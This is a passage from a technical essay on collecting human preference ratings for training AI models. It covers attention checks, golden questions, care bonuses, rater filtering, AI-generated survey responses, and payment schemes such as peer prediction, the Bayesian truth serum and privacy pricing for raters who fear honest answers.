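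Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their golden questions with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence identifying each as an attention check and giving the response to select. Everyone received £1, and those who got both checks right received another £0.50. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

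| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated careful from less careful people better, as the theory predicts, but only by about four points. With seven comparisons per person and 45 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is at least about ten points, so the result is consistent with golden questions being better but doesn't establish it.

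Two golden questions are also too few to judge one person. If careful people get a golden question right 95% of the time, a fully careful rater has a 90% chance of passing both, a rater with η = 0.8 has a 74% chance, and someone clicking at random has a 25% chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions, partly because raters can find ways around a small set. With 100 questions, the error rates are the same as in the earlier example with 100 repeats, because the chance of a right answer is again 95% for a fully careful rater and 86% for one with η = 0.8.

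An instructed attention check shows whether someone read an instruction. A rater can pass it and then guess on every real comparison, so it's best treated as a minimum standard.

### Ordinary users and two unequal models

A chatbot developer can't easily give its users golden questions or repeated questions, because the users write the prompts. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while casual users will pick each about equally often.

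If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ (mu), a user with care level η picks it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Suppose μ is 70%, and half of users are careful (η = 1) and half are casual (η = 0.2). Careful users pick the stronger model 70% of the time, and casual users pick it 54% of the time. A user who picks it in 14 of 20 comparisons has a 74% chance of being careful, and one who picks it in 10 of 20 has a 16% chance.

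In practice the developer doesn't know how many users are careful, so it uses expectation-maximization. It guesses what share are careful and uses that guess to calculate each user's chance of being careful. It then uses those chances to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. It then trains only on ratings from users who appear careful enough.

We can't estimate both μ and η from users' choices alone. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, μ could be 60% and the user fully careful, or μ could be 100% and η only 0.2. The researchers' main analysis therefore assumes that μ is already known and is the same for every user. They suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 examples and a true value of 60%, however, the margin of error is almost 14 points, so the estimate could easily fall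 close to 50%, where the method can't distinguish between users at all.

The method assumes that everyone has the same μ, so it can mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who likes short ones might read every word and still choose each model half the time, and the method would discard those ratings as random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements in the preference datasets they studied came from causes such as unclear tasks or differences in response style. *Users as Annotators* suggests grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies. A developer could also check whether the discarded users share a taste, such as brevity, before concluding that they were careless.

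The method also requires a history of each user's choices, so a developer that removes account codes to protect its users can't use it unless an independent custodian calculates the care levels first.

### Bonuses for care

Once the collector can measure care, it can pay raters for being careful. The simplest scheme is an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a check. Suppose δ = 0.1 and a rater gets $10 for matching on at least 86 of 100 repeats. The alternative in the table pays 25 cents for each match beyond 50.

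| Care level (η) | Chance of the $10 bonus | Average all-or-nothing bonus | Average proportional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | over 99.9% | $10.00 | $11.25 |
| 0.9 | 95% | $9.49 | $10.13 |
| 0.8 | 57% | $5.71 | $9.00 |

Suppose a rater values the effort of raising η by 0.1 at $1. Under the all-or-nothing scheme, going from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 51 cents to the average bonus, so the rater does better staying near 0.9. The proportional bonus rises by about $1.13 for each extra 0.1, so full care is worth the effort.

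The all-or-nothing bonus is also riskier for raters. At η = 0.9, a rater misses the bonus through bad luck about one time in twenty, and pay typically varies by about $2.20, compared with about 73 cents under the proportional scheme. Most people dislike such risk, so the company has to pay more on average to make the job equally attractive.

If raters kept their level of care fixed, more checking would exponentially shrink the chance that they fail through bad luck. But raters who understand the scheme respond to more accurate checks by letting their care drop closer to the pass mark, so some risk of failure remains.

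Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the gap between what the company gains in practice and what it would gain if it could observe care directly. With n checked items, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for all-or-nothing bonuses and 1/n for proportional ones. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the gap to about 44% of its size under all-or-nothing bonuses and to 25% under proportional ones. They prove that no contract can make the gap shrink at a faster rate than 1/n. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result for all-or-nothing bonuses to a broad class of checks, including golden questions.

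Each gap also depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much one checked item reveals about the rater's care and varies with the type of check. At η = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a repeat carries about 90 times as much information as an expert's judgement on a question that splits people 70–30, so a proportional scheme based on the expert's judgement would need about 90 times as many checked items to do equally well.

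These results assume that raters dislike risk and know how care affects their pay. Real raters probably calculate less precisely, as Treiman and colleagues' work on intuitive choices suggests. A proportional bonus still has a practical advantage with distrustful raters, because an unlucky miss costs them 25 cents in this example, not the whole $10. The bonus should come on top of guaranteed base pay, and the collector should calculate it from items unrelated to raters' opinions of employers or AI companies.

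### Whether filtering removes noise or people

Many collectors deal with inconsistent raters by deleting their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

The 13-point shift in average scores that the paper describes is the difference between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points. The more consistent raters were stricter, so filtering makes the dataset stricter.

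The way the researchers measured inconsistency makes it doubtful that the filter corrects a bias towards leniency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeating questions, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90, though the second person may be the more careful rater. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between strictness and consistency.

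An appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters at a time and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Raters are therefore split closely enough on some prompts that limiting the pool to either half can change the verdict.

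Some of the noise is real. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical material. They judged that the content gave people no real basis for a preference in 25 cases, and that people had formed a view on the spot in 14. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are their own interpretations.

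The researchers found no clear division between good and bad raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to be removing a particular demographic group. But it removes a disproportionate number of people with lenient views, who may object to having their opinions discarded as errors. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

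It seems better to filter items before filtering people. If most raters contradict themselves about a greeting, the collector should drop the greeting. If they contradict themselves about a political question, the collector can keep the answers and record that they are unstable. It should remove people only for failing on easy items, and report the results with and without them, because removing people can change the result even when everyone answered honestly. For example, if 700 raters prefer A and 300 prefer B, and the filter removes 30% of A's supporters but 10% of B's, A's share falls from 70% to 64.5%.

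Asking raters to explain their choices isn't a reliable alternative. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 cases, and their explanations were about as long as explanations of their real choices and took about as much time. One person chose an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

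Some participants who stayed silent had noticed the swaps, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness of them. Raters who think they could lose pay for complaining have a reason to keep quiet, so this kind of test could overstate how unstable distrustful raters' preferences are. Collectors also shouldn't use it as a routine check, because raters who discover the trick will have a good reason to distrust them.

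### Ratings produced by AI

The care model assumes that a careless rater guesses, but a rater can now paste both outputs into a chatbot and report its choice, or have an AI agent do the whole job. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls the resulting contamination of studies "LLM pollution" and distinguishes between partial help from AI and full delegation.

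Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person. It remembered its earlier answers and wrote more simply when the person had less education. According to CloudResearch, a survey company, it passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human (paper abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). AI agents have become much more capable since then.

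Westwood's tests show what an agent can do, but not how many survey participants use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the danger and confuse different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of chatbots so far, though two of its authors were Prolific employees. An outside researcher called the study's analysis rigorous but considered organised human fraud a broader challenge. In Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman reports that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who filled in surveys for money.

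*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on a large crowdwork platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. The paper also reports its own evidence of signs of AI use, both in single answers and in patterns across a person's full set of answers. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) reports that suspicious answers can pass attention checks, and recommends combining several kinds of validation.

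Most of this evidence concerns surveys with written answers. Comparisons may be harder to check because the rater leaves only a click. A chatbot will usually choose the same answer twice, so it passes checks that repeat a question. It should also do well on golden questions, especially those a reward model selected for having an obvious answer. If 30% of raters in each camp delegate the monitoring question to a chatbot that always picks B, A's share falls from 70% to 49%. Random clicking by the same raters would lower it only to 64%.

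To check whether raters are delegating their judgments to chatbots, the collector can run several common chatbots on its comparisons and see whether some raters agree with one of them unusually often on items that divide people. Agreement on easy items means little, because careful raters also choose those answers. Even on divisive items, a rater may sincerely share a chatbot's taste, so a match justifies asking questions but not withholding pay. Recording raters' screens might catch more delegation, but the Outlier complaints show why workers object to it.

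### What a consistent lie looks like

Suppose 100 comparisons concern employers. The company's expert always picks the employer-friendly answer, and δ is 0.1. Careful raters get 95% of golden questions right. The table shows the average scores of six raters.

| Rater | Matching repeats on employer questions | Golden questions right | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, honestly critical of employers | 95% | 95% | 3% |
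| Careful, honestly favours employers | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Critical of employers, guesses on 20% of items | 86% | 86% | 12% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Critical of employers, always reports the safe answer | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Uses a chatbot that always favours employers | 100% | about 100% | 100% |

A rater who consistently lies by giving the safe answer does at least as well on every check as an honest critic, and would earn slightly more from a bonus for answering repeated items consistently. A high score for care is therefore not evidence of honesty. These scores are reasonable if the only aim is to catch guessing, because the liar reads carefully enough to know which answer is safe. But a collector that tightens its checks may turn careless raters into careful liars, who would damage the results more than careless raters do.

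Comparing raters with one another doesn't expose a lie they all tell either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement would miss this. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but the argument also applies to shared fear. If all the raters are afraid of the same employer, they will agree on the safe answer. Payments based on how a rater's answers compare with other people's have the same problem.

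To detect falsification, the collector still needs evidence from outside the checks, such as the pilot comparing a company's results with a university's. If both halves of the pilot include repeats and golden questions, the collector can also see whether the two groups were equally careful.

### When checking makes raters more afraid

In the models of Liu, Wang and colleagues, raters care only about pay and effort, so better monitoring always helps the company. A distrustful rater also cares who sees the answers, and checking means that someone looks at them. If a manager starts reviewing individual answers, a rater who thought an employer had a 2% chance of learning about a vote for A may now put it at 10%. That would raise the expected harm from 8 cents back to 40. The review might make this rater more careful but less honest.

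Repeats and golden questions require less access to raters' answers than expert review does. A custodian can count the matches and correct answers and send the collector only a score for each code. The collector doesn't have to see what anyone thinks about employers, and a rater can ask the custodian to recount.

The collector should also tell raters that checks exist. In the Prolific experiment, the task description said that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions, but it didn't reveal which items counted. A collector could add that it never uses contested topics as golden questions, that changing one's mind occasionally is normal, and that nobody loses work after a single low score. Raters have little reason to believe this unless the custodian publishes how many people it flagged, how many passed the second check and how many lost work. The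 custodian could also report whether it flagged raters who chose A on sensitive questions more often than those who chose B.

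## Paying for truth when no answer is known to be right

Checks for carelessness can't catch a rater who reads both outputs and then gives the safe answer instead of an honest one. Economists and computer scientists have designed payments meant to make that lie unprofitable. In peer prediction, a rater's pay depends on how their answer relates to other raters' answers, so nobody has to know which answer is right.

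Most of these designs are meant to produce a truthful equilibrium, in which no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. Distrust can undermine this because frightened raters may not expect one another to be honest, and they may lose more by answering honestly than they gain from the payment.

### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

The simplest scheme would pay a rater $1 for giving the same answer as another rater chosen at random. Suppose a rater prefers B but thinks 65% of the others will choose A. The rater can then expect to earn 35 cents for reporting B and 65 cents for reporting A. If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, A gets every vote and the data don't show that anyone preferred B.

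If some of the majority lie out of fear, the same payment can give the rest a reason to lie even if they aren't afraid. In the monitoring example, if 40% of A's supporters report B out of fear, B gets 58% of the votes, and A's remaining honest supporters would earn 16 cents more on average by switching to B. Raters can also collect the full dollar without reading anything if they all see the same layout and always choose the left-hand answer.

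### Peer prediction with known probabilities

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed basing the payments on a model of how people's views are related. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues turned Jurca and Faltings's later version of the method into a game about Halloween candy. A group of children visits a house where either 20% or 70% of the candies are M&M's, with equal chances, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child in dollars, and the amount depends on both that child's report and another child's.

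| | Other child reports M&M's | Other child reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Child reports M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Child reports gummy bears | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A child's own candy is a clue to what the others have. If a child has M&M's, another child has a 59% chance of having them too, so the first child earns 92 cents on average by telling the truth and 67 by lying. If the first child has gummy bears, the chance that another child has M&M's is only 34%, and the first child earns 90 cents on average by telling the truth and 57 by lying.

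The method assumes that the collector and the raters all know these probabilities, and that the candies are independent draws once the house is fixed. For a comparison of chatbot answers, the collector would have to know how much a rater's preference for A raises the chance that others prefer A, and would normally need honest ratings to find out.

Honesty is a stable outcome, but so is every child always claiming M&M's. Each child then earns $1.50, compared with an average of 91 cents when everyone is honest.

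### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the collector to know the probabilities. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. The full method also scores the predictions, so that people have a reason to make them carefully.

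The method works if people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose raters who prefer A predict that 80% will choose A, while those who prefer B predict 60%. A rater who prefers A expects the other group's lower predictions to pull the average below 80%, so they expect A to be more common than the average prediction. A rater who prefers B also expects B to be more common than the average prediction, even though they think most raters will choose A.

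| Rater | Score the rater expects for reporting A | Score the rater expects for reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| Prefers B | −0.17 | +0.42 |

If 70% then honestly choose A, A scores −0.05 and B scores +0.20, because B was more common than the group predicted. The raters who chose A told the truth and still got the lower score, so a low score on one question is not evidence of lying.

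Prelec's proof assumes a large sample of people who start from the same beliefs, update them by the rules of probability, and expect the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, accept that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. But there is good support for the central idea, that people who give a particular answer expect it to be more common than other people do. In one experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign estimated that more of their fellow students would be willing than those who refused did, and dozens of later studies found the same pattern.

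At $1 a point, a rater who prefers A expects to gain only about 20 cents by being honest, which isn't enough if they expect 40 cents' worth of harm from voting for A. And if everybody gives the safe answer and predicts that everybody will, each answer scores ln(1/1), or zero, so the scoring doesn't penalize the shared lie.

### Subtracting the agreement that comes from luck

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed the need for predictions by giving each rater several tasks. A rater earns one unit for matching a peer's answer to the same task, and loses one unit if that answer also matches the peer's answer to a different task. The penalty cancels the reward for agreement that two raters would reach without reading the tasks.

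Suppose raters label outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, and 80% of labels are "acceptable". A rater who finds an output unacceptable expects only 40% of peers to agree, so a payment of one unit for agreement would earn them 0.4 units on average for the honest label and 0.6 for the lie. The new rule subtracts the chosen label's share of all labels, so "unacceptable" earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units on average and "acceptable" earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If everyone labels everything acceptable, each rater earns 1 − 1 = 0.

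The method assumes that tasks are statistically alike, that raters approach every task in the same way, and that a peer is more likely to hold an opinion if the rater holds it. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) point out in *Carrot and Stick* that comparisons aren't statistically alike because they are linked. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Their own method uses those links.

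### The bonus-penalty payment for comparisons

Suppose a rater compares A with B. The collector also has a third output, C, which one peer compares with B and another peer compares with A. If A is better than B, then C should beat B more often than it beats A. The rater gets a bonus for siding with the first peer and a penalty for siding with the second, which gives these payments in units:

| What the two peers choose | Rater reports A | Rater reports B |
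|---|---|---|
| C over B, and A over C | +2 | −2 |
| C both times, or C neither time | 0 | 0 |
| B over C, and C over A | −2 | +2 |

In the first row, the peers chose A over C and C over B, so a vote for A is consistent with their choices. In the last row, their choices imply the opposite order.

Suppose a rater who prefers A expects the first peer to choose C with probability 0.6 and the second to choose C with probability 0.4. Reporting A earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.4 units on average, and reporting B earns −0.4. At $0.50 a unit, the rater earns 40 cents more on average by truthfully reporting A. A rater who would give up more than 40 cents to avoid reporting honestly still gains by lying.

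Raters must be paid even more for honest answers because judging takes effort. In the monitoring example, raters are paid 50 cents per item, judging an item properly takes 20 cents' worth of effort, and spotting the safe answer takes 5 cents' worth. Random clicking earns no bonus on average. The table shows what the frightened rater is left with, in cents, after subtracting effort and expected harm.

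| Price of a unit | Honest vote for A | Random click | False vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus-penalty payment | −10 | 30 | 45 |
| $0.50 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| $1.50 | 50 | 30 | −15 |

At $0.50 a unit, a rater who would otherwise lie clicks at random instead. Honesty becomes the rater's best choice only above $1 a unit.

The payments also vary a lot. If the two peers choose independently, an honest rater at $0.50 a unit gains $1 on 36% of comparisons and loses $1 on 16%. Adding 2 units to every payment would prevent losses. The paper suggests adding 1, which would leave some payments negative. Shnayder and Parkes simulated several such methods on three million assessments from online courses. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, they connect this variability to risk, fairness and how well people learn the system.

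Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all raters come from one population with similar tastes and if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C by an even larger margin. When all raters use the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, though reporting the opposite of every judgement pays the same. They also prove that this is the only kind of payment that works in every such situation, apart from rescaling it or adding amounts that the rater can't influence. The collector may need extra comparisons to supply the peers, up to six times the original number.

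To test the idea on real preferences, the researchers took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and calculated what honest comparisons would have earned. The average payment would have been 0.138 units, and 78.5% of people would have earned a positive amount. Reversing a report reverses its payment, so honesty would have earned about 0.28 units more than lying on average, or 14 cents at $0.50 a unit. Offsetting a 40-cent harm would take about $1.45 a unit, before counting effort. Few people have a reason to lie about their taste in sushi, and nobody in this test chose answers with the payments in mind.

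### Scoring rankings by pairwise agreement

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers proposed a simpler rule for raters who rank several outputs. A rater gains a point for each pair of outputs that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. If the rater ranks the outputs A, C, B and the peer ranks them A, B, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the rater scores +1.

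This method still pays for agreement, but it avoids the earlier problem by assuming that, before reading, a rater has no reason to expect one output to be more popular than another. Say A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and each rater recognises the better one 70% of the time. A rater who prefers A then expects a peer to agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The same is true for a rater who prefers B, so each rater's own preference is the best guess at what the peer will choose. A rater who already knows that most people choose B still has a reason to report B, even if they prefer A.

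The rule also suits raters who dislike risk. An ordinary truthful equilibrium guarantees only that honesty earns the most on average. If honesty paid either nothing or $3 with equal chances, and a lie paid $1.40 for certain, a cautious rater might well lie. The 2026 paper proves a stronger property called stochastic dominance, which means that an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as any other ranking does. This also covers raters who only need a minimum score to get more work. If raters rank different subsets of outputs, the method compares each rater with one randomly chosen peer, because adding up the scores from several peers can make an honest rater more likely to receive the lowest payment.

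The proof assumes that the other raters are honest and that there is a common underlying order, which each rater is more likely to see correctly than in reverse. It allows some raters to be less reliable than others. The guarantee covers only the payment, so a rater still has a reason to lie if they expect an honest ranking to do more harm than the payment makes up for.

The researchers ran 600 simulated trials, each with 25 raters ranking 30 items, using two standard models of how people rank things. When a single rater among honest peers submitted random rankings, those rankings did worse than honest ones at every payment level. With many items to rank, a drop in a rater's accuracy also changed the payments more, relative to their random variation, than it did under the rival methods tested.

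The researchers then drew groups of 25 rankings from the sushi data. Actual rankings mostly earned more than random ones, but not at every payment level, so stochastic dominance didn't hold exactly. The more the researchers scrambled a ranking, the less it earned on average. They treated the sushi rankings as honest, and like the earlier sushi test, this one shows what the formula would pay but not how raters would respond.

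### Truth serum against a reason to lie

Weaver and Prelec tested the Bayesian truth serum on people who had a reason to lie. They asked participants which brands, historical figures, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so claiming to recognise many of them suggested lying or carelessness. Some participants earned extra for each item they claimed to recognise.

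The first experiment had 133 participants and paid $25 to the third of them with the highest truth-serum scores. The second had 117 and paid them according to their score on each item. Participants earned an extra 10 cents for each item they claimed in the first experiment and 25 cents in the second.

| What participants earned money for | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
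|---|---|---|
| Neither honesty nor claims | 20% | 24% |
| Each item claimed | 42% | 55% |
| Truth-serum score | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

These results are encouraging because the truth serum almost cancelled the effect of a direct payment for lying. But the researchers had made honesty worth more than lying. In the first experiment, participants could earn about $4 more by claiming everything, whereas a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33 on average. A collector who doesn't know how afraid raters are can't be sure that a bonus will outweigh their fear.

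Trust may also explain part of the effect. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the method rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, but showed no scores until the end, so participants had to take the claim on faith. In the second, participants saw what each answer paid as they went along. Those earning money both ways claimed fewer invented items as the survey progressed, with the rate falling by about 18 percentage points across 60 items.

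A third experiment gave 27 people the payments without explaining them or asking for honesty. They claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's control group and 13% in its truth-serum group. They too improved with practice. Distrustful raters might therefore learn to answer honestly from the payments alone, but a short job may end before they have learned. Pickard notes that most tests of the truth serum have been small, although Weaver and Prelec found scores fairly stable with 10 to 36 respondents.

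In the first experiment, one group earned money only for claiming items. The researchers calculated how the formula would have scored this group's answers. Claiming an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average and denying it +0.08, so the formula would have rewarded exaggeration because so many people exaggerated. The same could happen to a collector if many raters give false answers out of fear.

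### What players did with peer prediction

Gao and colleagues had 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk play their candy game. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of each other's reports after each round. Under the payments in the table above, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of games settled on honest reporting.

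The researchers then tried to discourage this. When they made agreement on either candy pay the same, players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In another version, identical reports from everyone paid only 15 cents each, while honesty would have paid 50 cents on average. Players mostly stopped coordinating, but they didn't settle on honesty in any game. By contrast, two-thirds of the players who received 90 cents whatever they reported told the truth in every round.

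Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, concludes that peer prediction made things worse in this setting because it gave people a reason to coordinate when many would have been honest without payment. Lehmann also finds that a 2020 study of long-term forecasting does not provide convincing evidence that such payments work.

The candy game differs from ordinary rating in ways that favour dishonesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) points out that reporting a candy takes little effort, and that nobody told the players honesty would pay if everyone else was honest. The instructions also said that players could claim either candy. The flat-pay players were alone and couldn't see anyone else's reports, so they differed from the other players in more than payment. The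 experiment is a good reason not to show regular groups of raters each other's answers, but it doesn't show how strangers who never see those answers would behave.

### When the safe answer is the common answer

Raters can also coordinate outside the rating page, in worker forums or group chats. The collector can stop simple agreements such as "always choose the first one" by shuffling the outputs, and the 2026 paper suggests also rephrasing the outputs. It proves that if raters can tell outputs apart only by their own judgement, no coordinated strategy pays more than honest rating.

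But raters usually can tell outputs apart in other ways, such as by length. The researchers acknowledge this problem and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. Frightened raters can coordinate just as easily, without talking to each other, because they can all see which answer is friendlier to employers.

Suppose A criticises workplace monitoring, B defends it, C is neutral, and every rater picks the answer friendlier to employers. The peers choose B over C and C over A. Under the bonus-penalty payment, a rater who falsely picks B over A earns 2 units every time, and one who honestly picks A loses 2. At $0.50 a unit, lying pays $2 more than honesty. In the earlier example, raters would have earned only 0.4 units on average if everyone had been honest. The ranking method has the same weakness, since raters agree on every pair if they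 all rank by friendliness to employers or all paste the outputs into the same chatbot.

The collector could choose a C that is friendlier to employers than both A and B. Peers looking for the safe answer would then pick C both times, and the rater would earn zero for either report. This removes the reward for the shared lie, but it doesn't reward honesty until some peers become honest. It is safer to use these payments only on questions where a pilot found little sign of falsification.

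### Honest raters in the minority

The truth serum can reward raters who know they are in the minority, as long as holding their opinion leads them to expect more people to share it than other raters expect. The bonus-penalty and ranking methods assume that raters have broadly similar tastes, so they give raters in the minority less protection.

A rater who prefers A in a population that mostly favours B might expect peers to choose C over B 40% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. The rater would then earn −0.4 units per comparison by answering honestly and 0.4 by lying. Over 100 such comparisons at $0.50 a unit, an honest minority rater would lose $20, while an honest majority rater with the opposite expectations would gain $20. The minority rater might start lying or leave, and either would make the majority look larger than it is. The 2024 paper describes a similar problem with phone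 buyers, where someone who wants the newest technology may have a reason to misreport when both peers want something cheap and stable.

One remedy is to compare raters with people like themselves. The 2024 paper also has a version for social networks, which rewards agreement with a friend and penalises agreement with a stranger. In a test on data about 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, honest answers about whether they listened to Lady Gaga would have earned an average of 0.37 units. But the collector needs to know who is friends with whom, and distrustful raters have good reason not to say.

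### Payments that raters can't check

Explaining a payment rule in detail can make answers worse. In *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), participants were told the probability of an event, then asked to report it under a payment rule designed to make honesty the best choice. Participants given full information about the incentives reported falsely more than 40% of the time, and only 15% were consistently truthful. The study didn't test peer prediction, which is usually harder to explain.

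Weaver and Prelec got better results when they told people that honesty would earn them more and left out the mathematics. This works only if people believe the claim, and a rater who distrusts the company has no reason to, particularly when the pay depends on answers the rater never sees.

Ranking agreement is the easiest of these rules to check, because a rater who has both rankings can count the matching pairs. To check a truth-serum score, the rater would need everyone's answers and predictions. An independent custodian could hold that data, publish the formula before work starts, and let a worker organisation recalculate a sample of payments. The custodian could also publish what raters would have earned on harmless questions if they had reversed their answers. This would give raters evidence that honest answers earn more on harmless questions, but no such evidence for the questions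 they are afraid to answer.

Payment records can also reveal raters' answers. If the collector sees that a rater earned 2 units on a comparison and knows what the two peers chose, it can work out the rater's vote. The custodian should therefore calculate the payments itself and pay each rater one total for a large batch of comparisons.

Randomized response hides the votes better but weakens the incentive. At ε = 1, randomly swapping both the rater's report and the peers' reports shrinks the gap between truth and lie from 0.8 units to about 0.17. It also reduces the harm the frightened rater avoids by lying, from 40 cents to about 18. Even so, the payment needed to offset that harm rises from $0.50 to about $1.08 a unit. Each gain or loss is then about $2.16 instead of $1, so pay varies roughly twice as much from one comparison to the next.

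## Paying raters for the risk they take

Peer prediction rewards a rater for an honest answer but doesn't compensate for the danger of giving one, so a collector could also pay for that danger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that how a developer obtains feedback determines which preferences the developer observes and how costly truthful feedback is. Most of the theory on paying for privacy assumes that people trust the collector, so it needs some adapting for raters who don't.

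### One price for everyone

In the workplace-monitoring example, 700 of 1,000 raters prefer answer A and expect an average of 40 cents' worth of harm from saying so. Suppose 200 of them expect 10 cents' worth, 300 expect 40 and 200 expect 70. Suppose also that the 300 raters who prefer B expect no harm. Judging the item takes each rater 20 cents' worth of effort. For now, assume everyone who takes part answers honestly.

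| Pay per rater | A's supporters who take part | B's supporters who take part | A's share | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 200 | 300 | 40% | $250 |
| 65 cents | 500 | 300 | 62.5% | $520 |
| 95 cents | 700 | 300 | 70% | $950 |

At 50 cents, A loses because most of its supporters stay away. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) call this selection bias. A collector that offers a single price gets data only from people who value their privacy at less than that price, and those people may differ from everyone else.

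Paying 95 cents removes the bias, but it means paying everyone what the most frightened raters need, even though B's supporters would work for little more than 20 cents. Reducing the danger may be cheaper. If a custodian cut each rater's expected harm to a fifth, the original 50 cents would attract all 1,000 raters. The total would be $500 instead of $950, before paying the custodian.

Extra pay for taking part doesn't give raters a reason to be honest, either. A rater who earns 95 cents for any answer still gains by voting falsely for B. The first models avoided this problem because they covered only data that people can withhold but not fake.

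### Privacy auctions and their limit

Ghosh and Roth imagine an analyst who wants to know how many people have an embarrassing medical condition. A hospital already holds the records, so people can't lie about their health, but they can exaggerate how much compensation they need. The analyst will publish only a noisy total with privacy level ε. Using a person's record this way can raise the chance of any later event, such as losing health insurance, by a factor of at most e^ε, which is close to 1 + ε when ε is small. Ghosh and Roth therefore suggest that a person's cost is roughly ε times what that person has at stake.

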